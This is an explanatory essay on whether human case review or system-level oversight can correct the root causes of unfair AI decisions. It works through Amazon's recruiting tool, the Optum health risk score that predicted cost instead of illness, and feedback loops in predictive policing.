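# Can human oversight correct the root causes of AI unfairness?

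## How a trained model comes to treat groups unequally, and what human oversight means

Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to, whom to treat first and whom to investigate. Some of these systems favour one sex or ethnic group over another even when people in both groups are equally qualified, equally ill or equally honest. A common answer in law and company policy is human oversight, meaning any arrangement in which people check an AI system and can change or stop what it does. Often this is just an employee looking at the system's output before anyone acts on it.

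Such a person can correct a wrong decision. It is less clear that they can do anything about the root cause, meaning the feature of the system's data, target, design or use that will keep producing the unfair pattern until someone changes it. The difficulty starts with how these systems learn their rules.

### Learning a rule from old cases

Developers train a model on records of past cases, called training data, instead of writing its rule themselves. Each record holds some facts about the case (the features) and an answer (the label). In hiring, the features might be the words on a CV, and the label whether the company hired the person. A learning procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the recorded labels as closely as possible, and the developers then run the model on new cases whose answers nobody knows yet. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine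 Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) expresses this as a search for the function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y) over the training examples, where x is the features, y is the label and J is the penalty for a wrong answer.

The formula has no term for fairness or for whether y was right. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, that "the computer necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth." Ordinary testing does not help much, because developers usually score the model on records held back from the same data, and if prejudice shaped the labels, it shaped the held-back labels too. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) points out that a model trained on tainted examples would therefore seem to perform well by the standard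 methods.

### Where the unfairness gets in

The most direct way a model learns to treat groups unequally is from past discriminatory decisions. If an employer has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions can learn to reject such applicants too. Similarly, if managers have given lower ratings to disabled workers who did the job as well as anyone else, the records show disabled workers doing it worse, and the learning procedure has no other evidence to correct them.

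Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example. Dastin's (2018) Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drew on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built about 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team trained them on CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models gave little weight to skills that nearly every applicant listed, such as the ability to write code, and more weight to verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in captain of a women's chess club. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, argues that a tool that looks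 for CVs resembling those in its training data will almost certainly reproduce the existing workforce.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool's ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. Engineers edited the models to ignore the particular terms they had found, but the models might still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. The tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin credits the discovery of the problem to the company's machine-learning specialists, not to anyone reading individual CVs.

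Groups can also be missing or nearly missing from the training data, which gives a model less information about them. This can happen even in a perfectly representative sample, because a minority that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of the records. Barocas and Selbst describe a firm with a few excellent older employees whose backgrounds differ from those of its many excellent younger ones. The learning procedure will pick up what distinguishes the younger group and probably miss what distinguishes the older. Image collections can also underrepresent groups. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of the images in ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and that a model trained on it recognised categories such as "bridegroom" less well in pictures from India or Pakistan.

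Collecting more data reduces some kinds of unfairness but not others. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with an invented example. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates and the new records contain the same prejudice. Equal representation also doesn't help when one model cannot fit every group. HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differs in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model for predicting diabetes complications may suit no group well even if all of them appear in equal numbers.

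The colleague's problem was his target, the quantity that a model is trained to predict. Choosing a target is hard because what users care about ("a good employee", "a successful student") has rarely been measured. Developers instead use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another, such as grade average for success at college, arrests for crime, or, in a US health risk score, the cost of care for illness. If the proxy is less accurate for one group, the model will be wrong about that group in a consistent direction. For example, police who patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily make more arrests there for the same amount of crime, and a model trained to predict arrests reproduces that difference as if it were a difference in criminality. With enough data, random errors in the labels average out, but errors that consistently run in one direction for one group do not.

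Features can also act as proxies for a trait that the law protects. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that built a tool to predict which employees would soon leave. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, that distance also carries a good deal of information about race, and Evolv dropped it, though other firms kept it. The predictor was accurate, so someone who checked the tool's forecasts one by one would have found no mistake to correct. Deleting the protected trait itself seldom helps, because other information will act as a proxy for it, as Cofone argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*.

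Many models return a score, and someone must choose the pass mark. Suppose that old appraisals took five points off everyone in one group. The scores would still rank the best people in that group above the rest of it, but a single pass mark for everyone would exclude more of the group than it should. Moving the mark reduces one kind of error but increases another, and people disagree about which matters more. In Suresh and Guttag's policing example, officers may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while the communities they police may care most about false alarms. People also use scores for purposes they weren't designed for, as when a court considers a forecast of future crime in deciding the length of a sentence.

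Finally, a model can come to treat groups unequally through its use. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the data that it or its successor later learns from. If a factory watches one group of workers more closely, it will record more mistakes by that group, and the record then seems to justify watching them even more closely. Bias reinforcement occurs when a disparity persists or grows because the loop returns it to the training data. The standard example is predictive policing, in which a model's decisions help produce its next training data.

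### Measuring the gap

A disparity is a difference between groups in how often a system selects them, flags them or judges them wrongly. *The Rules of the City of New York*, which cover automated hiring tools, define the selection rate as the number of people who go forward divided by the number who applied. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. Dividing one group's rate by another's gives the selection-rate ratio, with 1 meaning equal rates. The city calls this the impact ratio and always divides by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate.

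Under guidelines that date from 1978, the EEOC (2024) generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on a handful of applicants. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a plan to rescind the guidelines from January 2027, although the statute under which workers can sue over unequal impact would stay the same. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The ratio would still be useful for comparing groups if the guidelines were rescinded.

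A ratio of selection rates does not measure whether the people selected were qualified. An employer could reach a perfect 1 by rejecting good candidates from the favoured group. It is therefore also worth measuring what share of the qualified people in each group any system selects.

### Case review and system-level oversight

"Human oversight" covers two different activities. In case review, a person looks at the system's output on one individual and accepts or changes it. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is an override. In system-level oversight, people examine a system's data, design and overall results, and have the power to change or withdraw it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, between "systemic" oversight, which happens before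 a system produces any advice, and "individual" oversight, which happens after.

System-level oversight and case review can each happen at different stages. New York's rules require system-level oversight before use. According to DCWP, the city department that enforces them, an independent auditor must have tested a hiring tool for bias within the preceding year, and the employer must post a summary of the results. An agency can also study a system after a year in service and withdraw it. Case review can happen before a decision takes effect or only when someone appeals. Review on appeal reaches only people who complain, and a job candidate may never find out that an automated tool was involved.

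Suresh and Guttag's notation helps separate case review from system-level oversight. They treat the final decision as the result of a function h, which takes in the model's prediction and z, information from outside the model. When a person reviews a case, that person's judgement is h. The choice of whom to sample, the choice of what to measure and the learned rule all come earlier, so overriding the model's prediction doesn't change them. If "human oversight" means case review alone, the answer to whether it can correct the root causes of unfairness is close to no by definition, unless somebody collects the overrides and uses them to alter the system. If it means system-level oversight, the answer is open, because the people in charge can reach the root cause but still have to identify it correctly and be willing to act. For example, Amazon's engineers had complete access to their models,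 but their first repair was to edit out a few words.

People still have sensible reasons to want case review. A model works only from the features in its records, whereas a human reviewer may have other relevant information, the z in the notation. A recruiter may know that an obscure college trains excellent technicians, and a doctor can see that the patient in the room does not match the file. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the psychological research, lists further reasons why people feel better about an AI system when a human is involved. They expect a person to consider individual circumstances, show empathy, and be easier to talk to and perhaps persuade. They also assume they can ask for an explanation, and they expect someone to answer for the decision if it goes wrong.

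Much of that research concerns what people believe about reviewers, which may differ from what reviewers achieve. In-Mind describes the evidence that oversight reduces risk as uncertain. It points out that if a diagnostic tool is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%, it is unclear how the doctor would know which of the tool's answers to reject. The doctor could still add something if the two tend to go wrong on different patients. An explanation or an appeal is also worth little if the reviewer cannot understand the output or has no authority to change it.

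Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and a reviewer with this bias will approve discriminatory advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. Gaudeul and colleagues observe that an averse reviewer may reject a fair system's recommendations and so undo the work that made it fair.

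### A shortlist, worked through

Even a reviewer with neither failing runs into limits, as a hypothetical example shows. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 are qualified. A model shortlists 270 people from A and 180 from B, all of them qualified. The selection rates are 27% and 18%, a ratio of 0.67. The model has missed 30 qualified people in A and 120 in B.

| | Shortlisted from A | Shortlisted from B | Selection-rate ratio |
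|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 270 | 180 | 0.67 |
| Reviewer sees only the shortlist and approves it | 270 | 180 | 0.67 |
| Reviewer sees everybody and rescues a third of those missed | 280 | 220 | 0.79 |
| Next month, unchanged model alone | 270 | 180 | 0.67 |

A reviewer who receives only the shortlist cannot recover the 120 people missing from it and can only remove people who are on it. Removing 90 qualified people from group A would bring the ratio to exactly 1 but would not help anyone in group B.

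If the reviewer sees every applicant, the 1,550 rejected files include 150 qualified people, and the reviewer finds a third of them, 10 from group A and 40 from group B. Those fifty people now get an interview. The share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist rises from 60% to 73% in group B and from 90% to 93% in group A. The ratio of group B's share to group A's rises to 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold. If the reviewer finds missed applicants at the same rate in both groups, that rate would have to be three in eight for the ratio to reach 0.8, and the reviewer would have to find all of them for it to reach 1.

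Next month another 2,000 people apply, in the same proportions. The model has not changed, so it again shortlists 270 and 180, and the reviewer must start again on the remaining 1,550 files. If the reviewer is ill or in a hurry, the ratio falls back towards 0.67.

The reviewer may not notice the pattern. Roughly one in seven rejected files from group B belongs to a qualified person, compared with one in 24 from group A, but each wrongful rejection looks like an ordinary mistake on its own. The difference appears only when someone compares results by group across all cases, which is already system-level oversight. Someone would then have to find out whether the cause lies in the labels, the sample, the target or the cut-off, since each needs a different repair.

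The reviewer's corrections could help with that repair if the developers add them to the training data, but the developers would have to be careful with the other records. Even after this fairly diligent review, the company's records still list 100 qualified people as rejected, 80 of them from group B. If the developers trained a new model on those records as they stand, they would be treating all 100 rejections as correct.

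## A US health risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complex health problems extra appointments and a team of nurses to help coordinate their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one of the most widely used of these tools gave Black patients the same risk scores as considerably healthier White patients. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the tool as Impact Pro, a product of Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

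The root cause of the unfairness was that the tool predicted what a patient's care would cost, and hospitals used that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient would need. Doctors also reviewed many of the cases, so we can use the study to compare the effect of their review with the effect that a different prediction target would have had on patients at the same hospital.

### How the hospital used the score

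The researchers used records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015 to compare 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified only as White. All of them had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain differences in their care. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, counting each patient once for every year they appeared in the data.

The hospital used two score thresholds. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile, the top 3%, for the programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own primary care doctor. The doctor received information from the patient's health records and insurance claims and had to consider whether the patient would benefit from the programme. Nobody prompted doctors to consider patients below the 55th percentile. Only 1.3% of the sample enrolled, so more than half of the patients above the automatic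 threshold did not join. Who could join also depended on some administrative factors, such as which practice a patient attended.

These were fairly good conditions for case review. The reviewers were doctors assessing their own patients, they had information beyond the score, and they had real influence over who enrolled.

### Why cost looked like a sensible target

The tool used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race.

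The developers had good reasons to choose spending. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told the US Senate Finance Committee that health datasets have no variable called "future health needs", but they do record spending in dollars for everyone with insurance. Sick people generally need and receive more care, so spending rises with illness. Hospitals also ran the programmes partly to save money, which made patients with large future bills natural candidates. The rest of the industry also used spending. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used tools, it scored them on how well they predicted cost.

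However, spending measures the care people receive, and some people receive less than they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if they were getting treatment late. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

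An accurate forecast of spending will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient. Making the forecast more accurate does not help, because less money really is spent on Black patients with the same level of illness.

It also means that the tool could pass a standard fairness test. A score R is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome Y whatever their race:

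E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same healthcare costs the following year. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia.

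To estimate how many places this gap affected, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no tool could know in advance, so 46.5% measures the disparity rather than predicting what a better model would achieve. None of the models the researchers trained came close to that share.

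### What the doctors' review achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with those whom four other rules would have chosen for the same number of places. They trained their own models for the rules that required predictions of illness or cost.

| How the places are filled | Black share of those enrolled | Share of the sample's chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' review | 19.2% | 3.3% |
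| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Patients with the most predicted illness among those with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted illness | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The random choice is the best baseline for judging the doctors. It enrols the same proportion of patients at each score level as the doctors did, but picks them by lottery. The share of Black patients was 0.9 percentage points higher among those the doctors enrolled than under the random choice. The reported P value for this difference is 0.83, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

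If the doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness at each level of the score, the Black share of those enrolled would have been 8.6 percentage points higher than under the lottery, even with everyone's score unchanged. Their actual choices raised it by about a tenth of that. The patients they enrolled were also no sicker overall than the lottery's, with about the same share of the sample's chronic conditions. The doctors may have had other good reasons for their choices, such as knowing who would answer a nurse's calls, and the eligibility rules may have limited their choices in some cases. Still, their review barely changed the racial gap that the score had produced.

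The doctors' decisions also could not feed back into the model, because the manufacturer had trained it on national data with spending as the label, and a doctor's opinion that a patient needs help could not serve as that label.

In Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), the company, Optum, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". It said hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. This hospital did combine them, and it made very little difference.

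One fair objection is that the study covered only one hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, who asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it, and said that good practice draws on several kinds of information. National data from the manufacturer later confirmed the score's bias, but nobody repeated the comparison with doctors' decisions, and doctors elsewhere may have done better. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who chose patients without a score. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that auditors should always make that kind of comparison, because in Ghani's unpublished analyses people were even more biased than the machine-learning systems. The tool may therefore have been an improvement on unaided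 referral, but that would not make the doctors' review of it any more effective.

### Changing the target

The researchers then tested the effect of changing only the prediction target. They trained three models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third, again leaving out race. The first model predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions active that year. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

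Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost made the score modestly worse at finding expensive patients. Patients in the top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% under the cost model. However, their share of all active chronic conditions rose from 10.5% to 14.8%, which better matched the programme's purpose.

After finishing this analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal risk scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the sample, the features and the training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

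That result comes from a test on existing data. The researchers hoped that the company would build an improved target into a later version, but the paper does not report one in use. A repaired model can also still fail in practice, as Amsterdam's welfare fraud model did. Even so, the test shows that the people who control a model can remove most of this kind of bias with ordinary methods. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning the algorithm with another variable is easy, and that the hard part is choosing the variable.

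This was system-level oversight, and it happened partly by luck. According to Nature, the researchers were studying whether care programmes worked when they noticed the problem during routine statistical checks. They had the tool's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get to see together. Regulators became involved only after publication. That October, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, asking the company to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune, the company replied that the researchers had confirmed its model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the tool was unfair because it was designed to predict cost instead of illness.

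### What a doctor can't see in one file

A doctor who opens the file of a Black patient with five chronic conditions and a score at the 97th percentile would see nothing wrong, because the patient is ill and the score is high. To notice the bias, the doctor would have to know that White patients with the same score typically have about one condition fewer, which is not in the file. Checking the prediction a year later would not help either, because the patient's spending will probably be close to what the tool forecast.

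Places in the programme are also limited, so the decision to enrol a patient depends on whether they need a place more than thousands of others do. Doctors who see only their own patients can't easily make that comparison, so the score is supposed to make it for them. If the ranking is wrong, reading each file carefully will not reveal the error.

A doctor who knew that the score predicted spending could correct for that. But Obermeyer told the Senate committee that many developers describe predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that, in this case, clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect years of undertreatment.

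The calibration test reveals a wrong target when auditors run it across many patients and replace cost with a measure of what the programme is meant to address, such as chronic conditions or blood pressure. In his testimony, Obermeyer recommends that public insurance programmes require such tests before they pay for an algorithm. Auditors need the algorithm's predictions, an independent dataset and a clear statement of what the algorithm is supposed to predict, but companies can keep its inner workings secret. The statement matters because an auditor who accepted cost as the right outcome would have passed Optum's tool.

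Comparing possible prediction targets for bias can require data from only a small number of patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares how well a model can learn each target for each group. Its developers tested it on data from this same case, using 1,024 patients (about 3% of those available), half of them Black. They report that this was enough to identify whether total cost, avoidable cost or chronic conditions produced the least bias. A hospital could run a check like this before it buys or builds a tool.

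Asking what a model predicts is less useful for some newer systems. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), an audit of language models that simulate mental health patients, notes that there is no equivalent question to ask about a language model. The audit instead compared the models' outputs with a real population to find where the errors were concentrated.

### Risk scores since 2019

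Health algorithms are still commonly trained to predict cost. Obermeyer told the senators in February 2024 that many of the biased algorithms remained in use, although KFF Health News' *The Health 202* reports that he was unsure whether the one in the 2019 study was still on the market. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, also from 2024, reports that outreach programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically rely on models trained to predict high costs. A 2026 review, *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, reports that researchers still often measure health by spending or by how frequently people use services.

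Some developers have examined their own scores. Milliman (2020) tested its risk models for racial bias with measures similar to those in the *Science* paper. Its models leave out patients' past costs so that wasteful treatment does not inflate a score. *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events* (Goetschius, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that scores Medicare patients every month on their risk of avoidable hospital events. These events should be closer to need than total spending is, though the model could still miss people who are ill and never reach a hospital.

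Better prediction alone has not solved the problem. The US government pays private Medicare plans according to how much it expects each member's care to cost. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) presents a model called Franklin that predicts these costs more accurately than the current formula. For disabled people, it explains 49% of the variation in spending (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 20% for the formula. But in the main group of beneficiaries, African-American and Hispanic people were over-represented at the low end of both predicted and actual costs. The paper warns that reproducing actual spending more closely may not bring the desired change.

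*Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) instead changes the payment formula's target. It measures disparities in spending, uses them to set fairer spending targets for disadvantaged groups, and develops two algorithms to meet those targets. According to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, this can make payments fairer without reducing overall predictive performance. But paying a plan more for its Black members doesn't guarantee that the plan will spend the money on their care.

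Recorded illness, the obvious replacement for cost, can also be a biased target. A patient's record usually contains a diagnosis only if the patient saw a doctor who looked for the disease. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, cite the Optum case as evidence that a thoughtful choice of target can fix this kind of bias "at least in some circumstances". But they warn that a diabetes model trained only on past diagnoses could underestimate risk in groups with less access to care. A blood test result is a better label for diabetes than a past diagnosis.

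*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) shows how much that choice can matter. It compared models for choosing which 10% of people without a recorded diagnosis should have a test. Training the model on measured blood values instead of recorded diagnoses raised the share of undiagnosed diabetes it caught among non-white participants from 32% to 89%, with no change among white participants. Most of this improvement came from testing 74% of non-white people instead of 26%. About 3% of those tested had diabetes-range blood sugar under either model. Training on blood values moved tests towards the group in which undiagnosed diabetes was more common, but hardly improved the selection of individuals within that group.

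The same weakness affects the figures for Optum's tool. Obermeyer and colleagues counted the chronic conditions diagnosed in patients' records, and used those counts to measure both the original bias and its 84% reduction. If Black patients also had more unrecorded illnesses than White patients, both the original bias and the bias that remained after the repair were larger than the study found.

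## Predictive policing: when a model's decisions produce its next training data

The doctors who reviewed Optum's risk scores could not change the model, because their opinions never entered its training data. Police officers who follow crime forecasts do supply training data. A forecast influences where they patrol, their patrols influence which crimes they record, and those records go into the next forecast. The officers have more influence over the model than the doctors had, but it is mostly unintentional and tends to reinforce the forecast.

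### How place-based forecasting works

Place-based systems divide a city into small areas and predict which will have the most crime over the next day or shift. In a Los Angeles trial, for example, officers received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, and patrolled them when they had time to spare.

Much of the research concerns PredPol, one of the largest American vendors and one of the few to publish its algorithm. The method comes from earthquake models, in which one shock makes aftershocks nearby more likely. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the expected crime rate in region r at time t as

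λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the region's background rate, and the sum is over incidents already recorded there, at times t_i. Each incident immediately raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ, and the effect fades at a rate set by ω. PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral because it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

However, the t_i are times of recorded incidents, and recorded crime is only a proxy for crime. An offence is recorded if an officer comes across it or somebody reports it. What officers come across depends on where they are, and what gets reported depends partly on whether residents trust the police enough to call. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) concludes that software trained on such records predicts future policing rather than future crime.

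### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac tested this with drug offences in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland and varied mainly with population density. But the police department's 2010 drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

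The researchers then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. At this stage the algorithm's predictions were not feeding back into its data, so the disparity came from the skew already in the police records.

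In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers sent to a flagged location would record 20% more crime there, and they added those extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The added crimes reinforced the model's bias, raising the predicted crime rate in flagged locations, relative to the rest of the city, above its level in the first simulation.

The 20% was an assumption, and the deployment was hypothetical. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that Oakland's police turned the software down. The survey estimates also place drug users at their homes, though people may buy or sell drugs elsewhere. HRDAG, the research group behind the study, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey,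 because even a perfectly representative record would become unrepresentative once officers found extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them. That seems right, but the twofold racial gap does depend on the survey.

### Two districts with equal crime

The effect of a crime forecast depends heavily on how police use it. In a simple example, two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Patrols find ten incidents a day in total, divided between the districts in proportion to patrol time.

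| How police use the records | Records after ten days | First district's share |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow the recorded shares | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| All patrols go to the district with more records | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| Patrols split evenly | 110 and 90 | 55% |
| Patrols follow the recorded shares, and residents of each district also report five crimes a day | 168 and 132 | 56% |

If police divide patrols in proportion to each district's recorded incidents, they find six incidents a day in the first district and four in the second, so the first district's share of records stays at 60% on average. If they send every patrol to the district with more records, its share reaches 80% after ten days and 90% after thirty. Systems that flag a fixed number of top-ranked places are closer to this second rule. Nobody in the example records a false incident or treats anyone unfairly during a patrol.

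### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues analysed the same process with chance included. Their model has one officer, two districts and an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for a district, and its share of the balls represents the current estimate of that district's share of crime. Each day the officer draws a ball and goes to the district of that colour. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer found a crime.

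The assumptions favour the system. The officer finds crime at its true rate, so a visit to a district with crime rate λ adds a ball with probability λ. At first, the analysis counts only crimes that officers find.

When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting records and luck. This value is a random draw from a Beta(n_r, n_b) distribution, where n_r and n_b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the average result is 60%, and about two thirds of runs would end between 55% and 65%. More data does not move the estimate towards the correct 50%.

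When the crime rates differ, the urn overreacts. If it holds n_A balls for district A and n_B for district B, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" (Ensign et al., 2018) models patrol decisions as draws from an urn that holds balls for two districts. Police visit the district whose ball is drawn, and if they find crime there, another ball for that district is added. The district with more crime gains balls faster, which brings more visits and so more balls. The paper proves that this district's share of visits tends to 100%, even if the crime rates are 11% and 10%. A split proportional to crime would be about 52 to 48.

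This result describes the very long run, which makes it a little less alarming. If both districts start with 50 balls, the one with the 11% rate reaches a 60% share only after roughly 7,000 recorded incidents. But the shift is faster when crime rates differ more or when old records are discarded, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier district. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending all of them there.

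Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they arrive wherever the officer goes. Let w_d and w_r be the weights on discovered and reported crimes, d the rate at which officers discover crime in a district they visit, and r the rate at which residents report it. District A's share x then settles at a solution of

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + w_r r_A = 0, where Δ = w_d(d_B − d_A) and R = w_r(r_A + r_B)

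If the districts have equal crime and residents report it equally, x is one half, which is correct. With the Oakland figures and equal weights, x is about 60% instead of 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues stress that 60% is still wrong, but it is far better than 100%. The improvement depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate.

Their correction discounts incidents found where patrols are frequent. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one for that district only if the two colours differ. If s is district A's current share of the balls, the chance of adding a ball for A is s × λ_A × (1 − s), and the chance of adding one for B is (1 − s) × λ_B × s. Both contain the factor s(1 − s), so new balls are added in the ratio of the true crime rates. In the two-district example, the police would keep 40% of the six incidents they found in the first district and 60%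 of the four they found in the second, or 2.4 from each. The first district's share would fall to 57% after ten days and keep falling towards 50%.

Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. A police department could apply the correction by filtering the data it gives to PredPol, without access to the software's inner workings. In 300 one-year simulations, the filtered forecasts were noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio. The filter needs some patrols in every district, however, because it cannot reweight incidents that nobody found. Ensign and colleagues also warn that the filter may fail if discoveries or reports do not reflect actual crime.

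### Officers as reviewers and as data

Applying that filter is system-level oversight. The usual human check is closer to case review, in which a commander or patrol officer looks at the forecast and decides whether to follow it. If an officer follows it to the first district and finds ten real incidents, the forecast looks right. To discover the error, the officer would need to know what the same patrol would have found in the second district.

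Overrides do change the training data here. Suppose all patrols normally go to the district with more records, but one day in five a commander sends them to the other district. After ten days, the first district has 70% of the records, instead of the 80% it would have without overrides. Its share still eventually rises towards 80%, because it gets 80% of the patrols. To make the records equal again, the commander would have to ignore the forecast and split the patrols evenly, which is hard to justify when every report seems to show more crime in one place.

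Officers also decide whom to stop and what to write down. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler acknowledges a concern that officers may be more suspicious of a minority resident inside a flagged area than of the same person outside it. If so, the forecast changes how closely officers watch people as well as where they patrol. A commander working without a forecast may not be fair either. Lum and Isaac note that human analysts have often used the same records, in many cases with discriminatory results.

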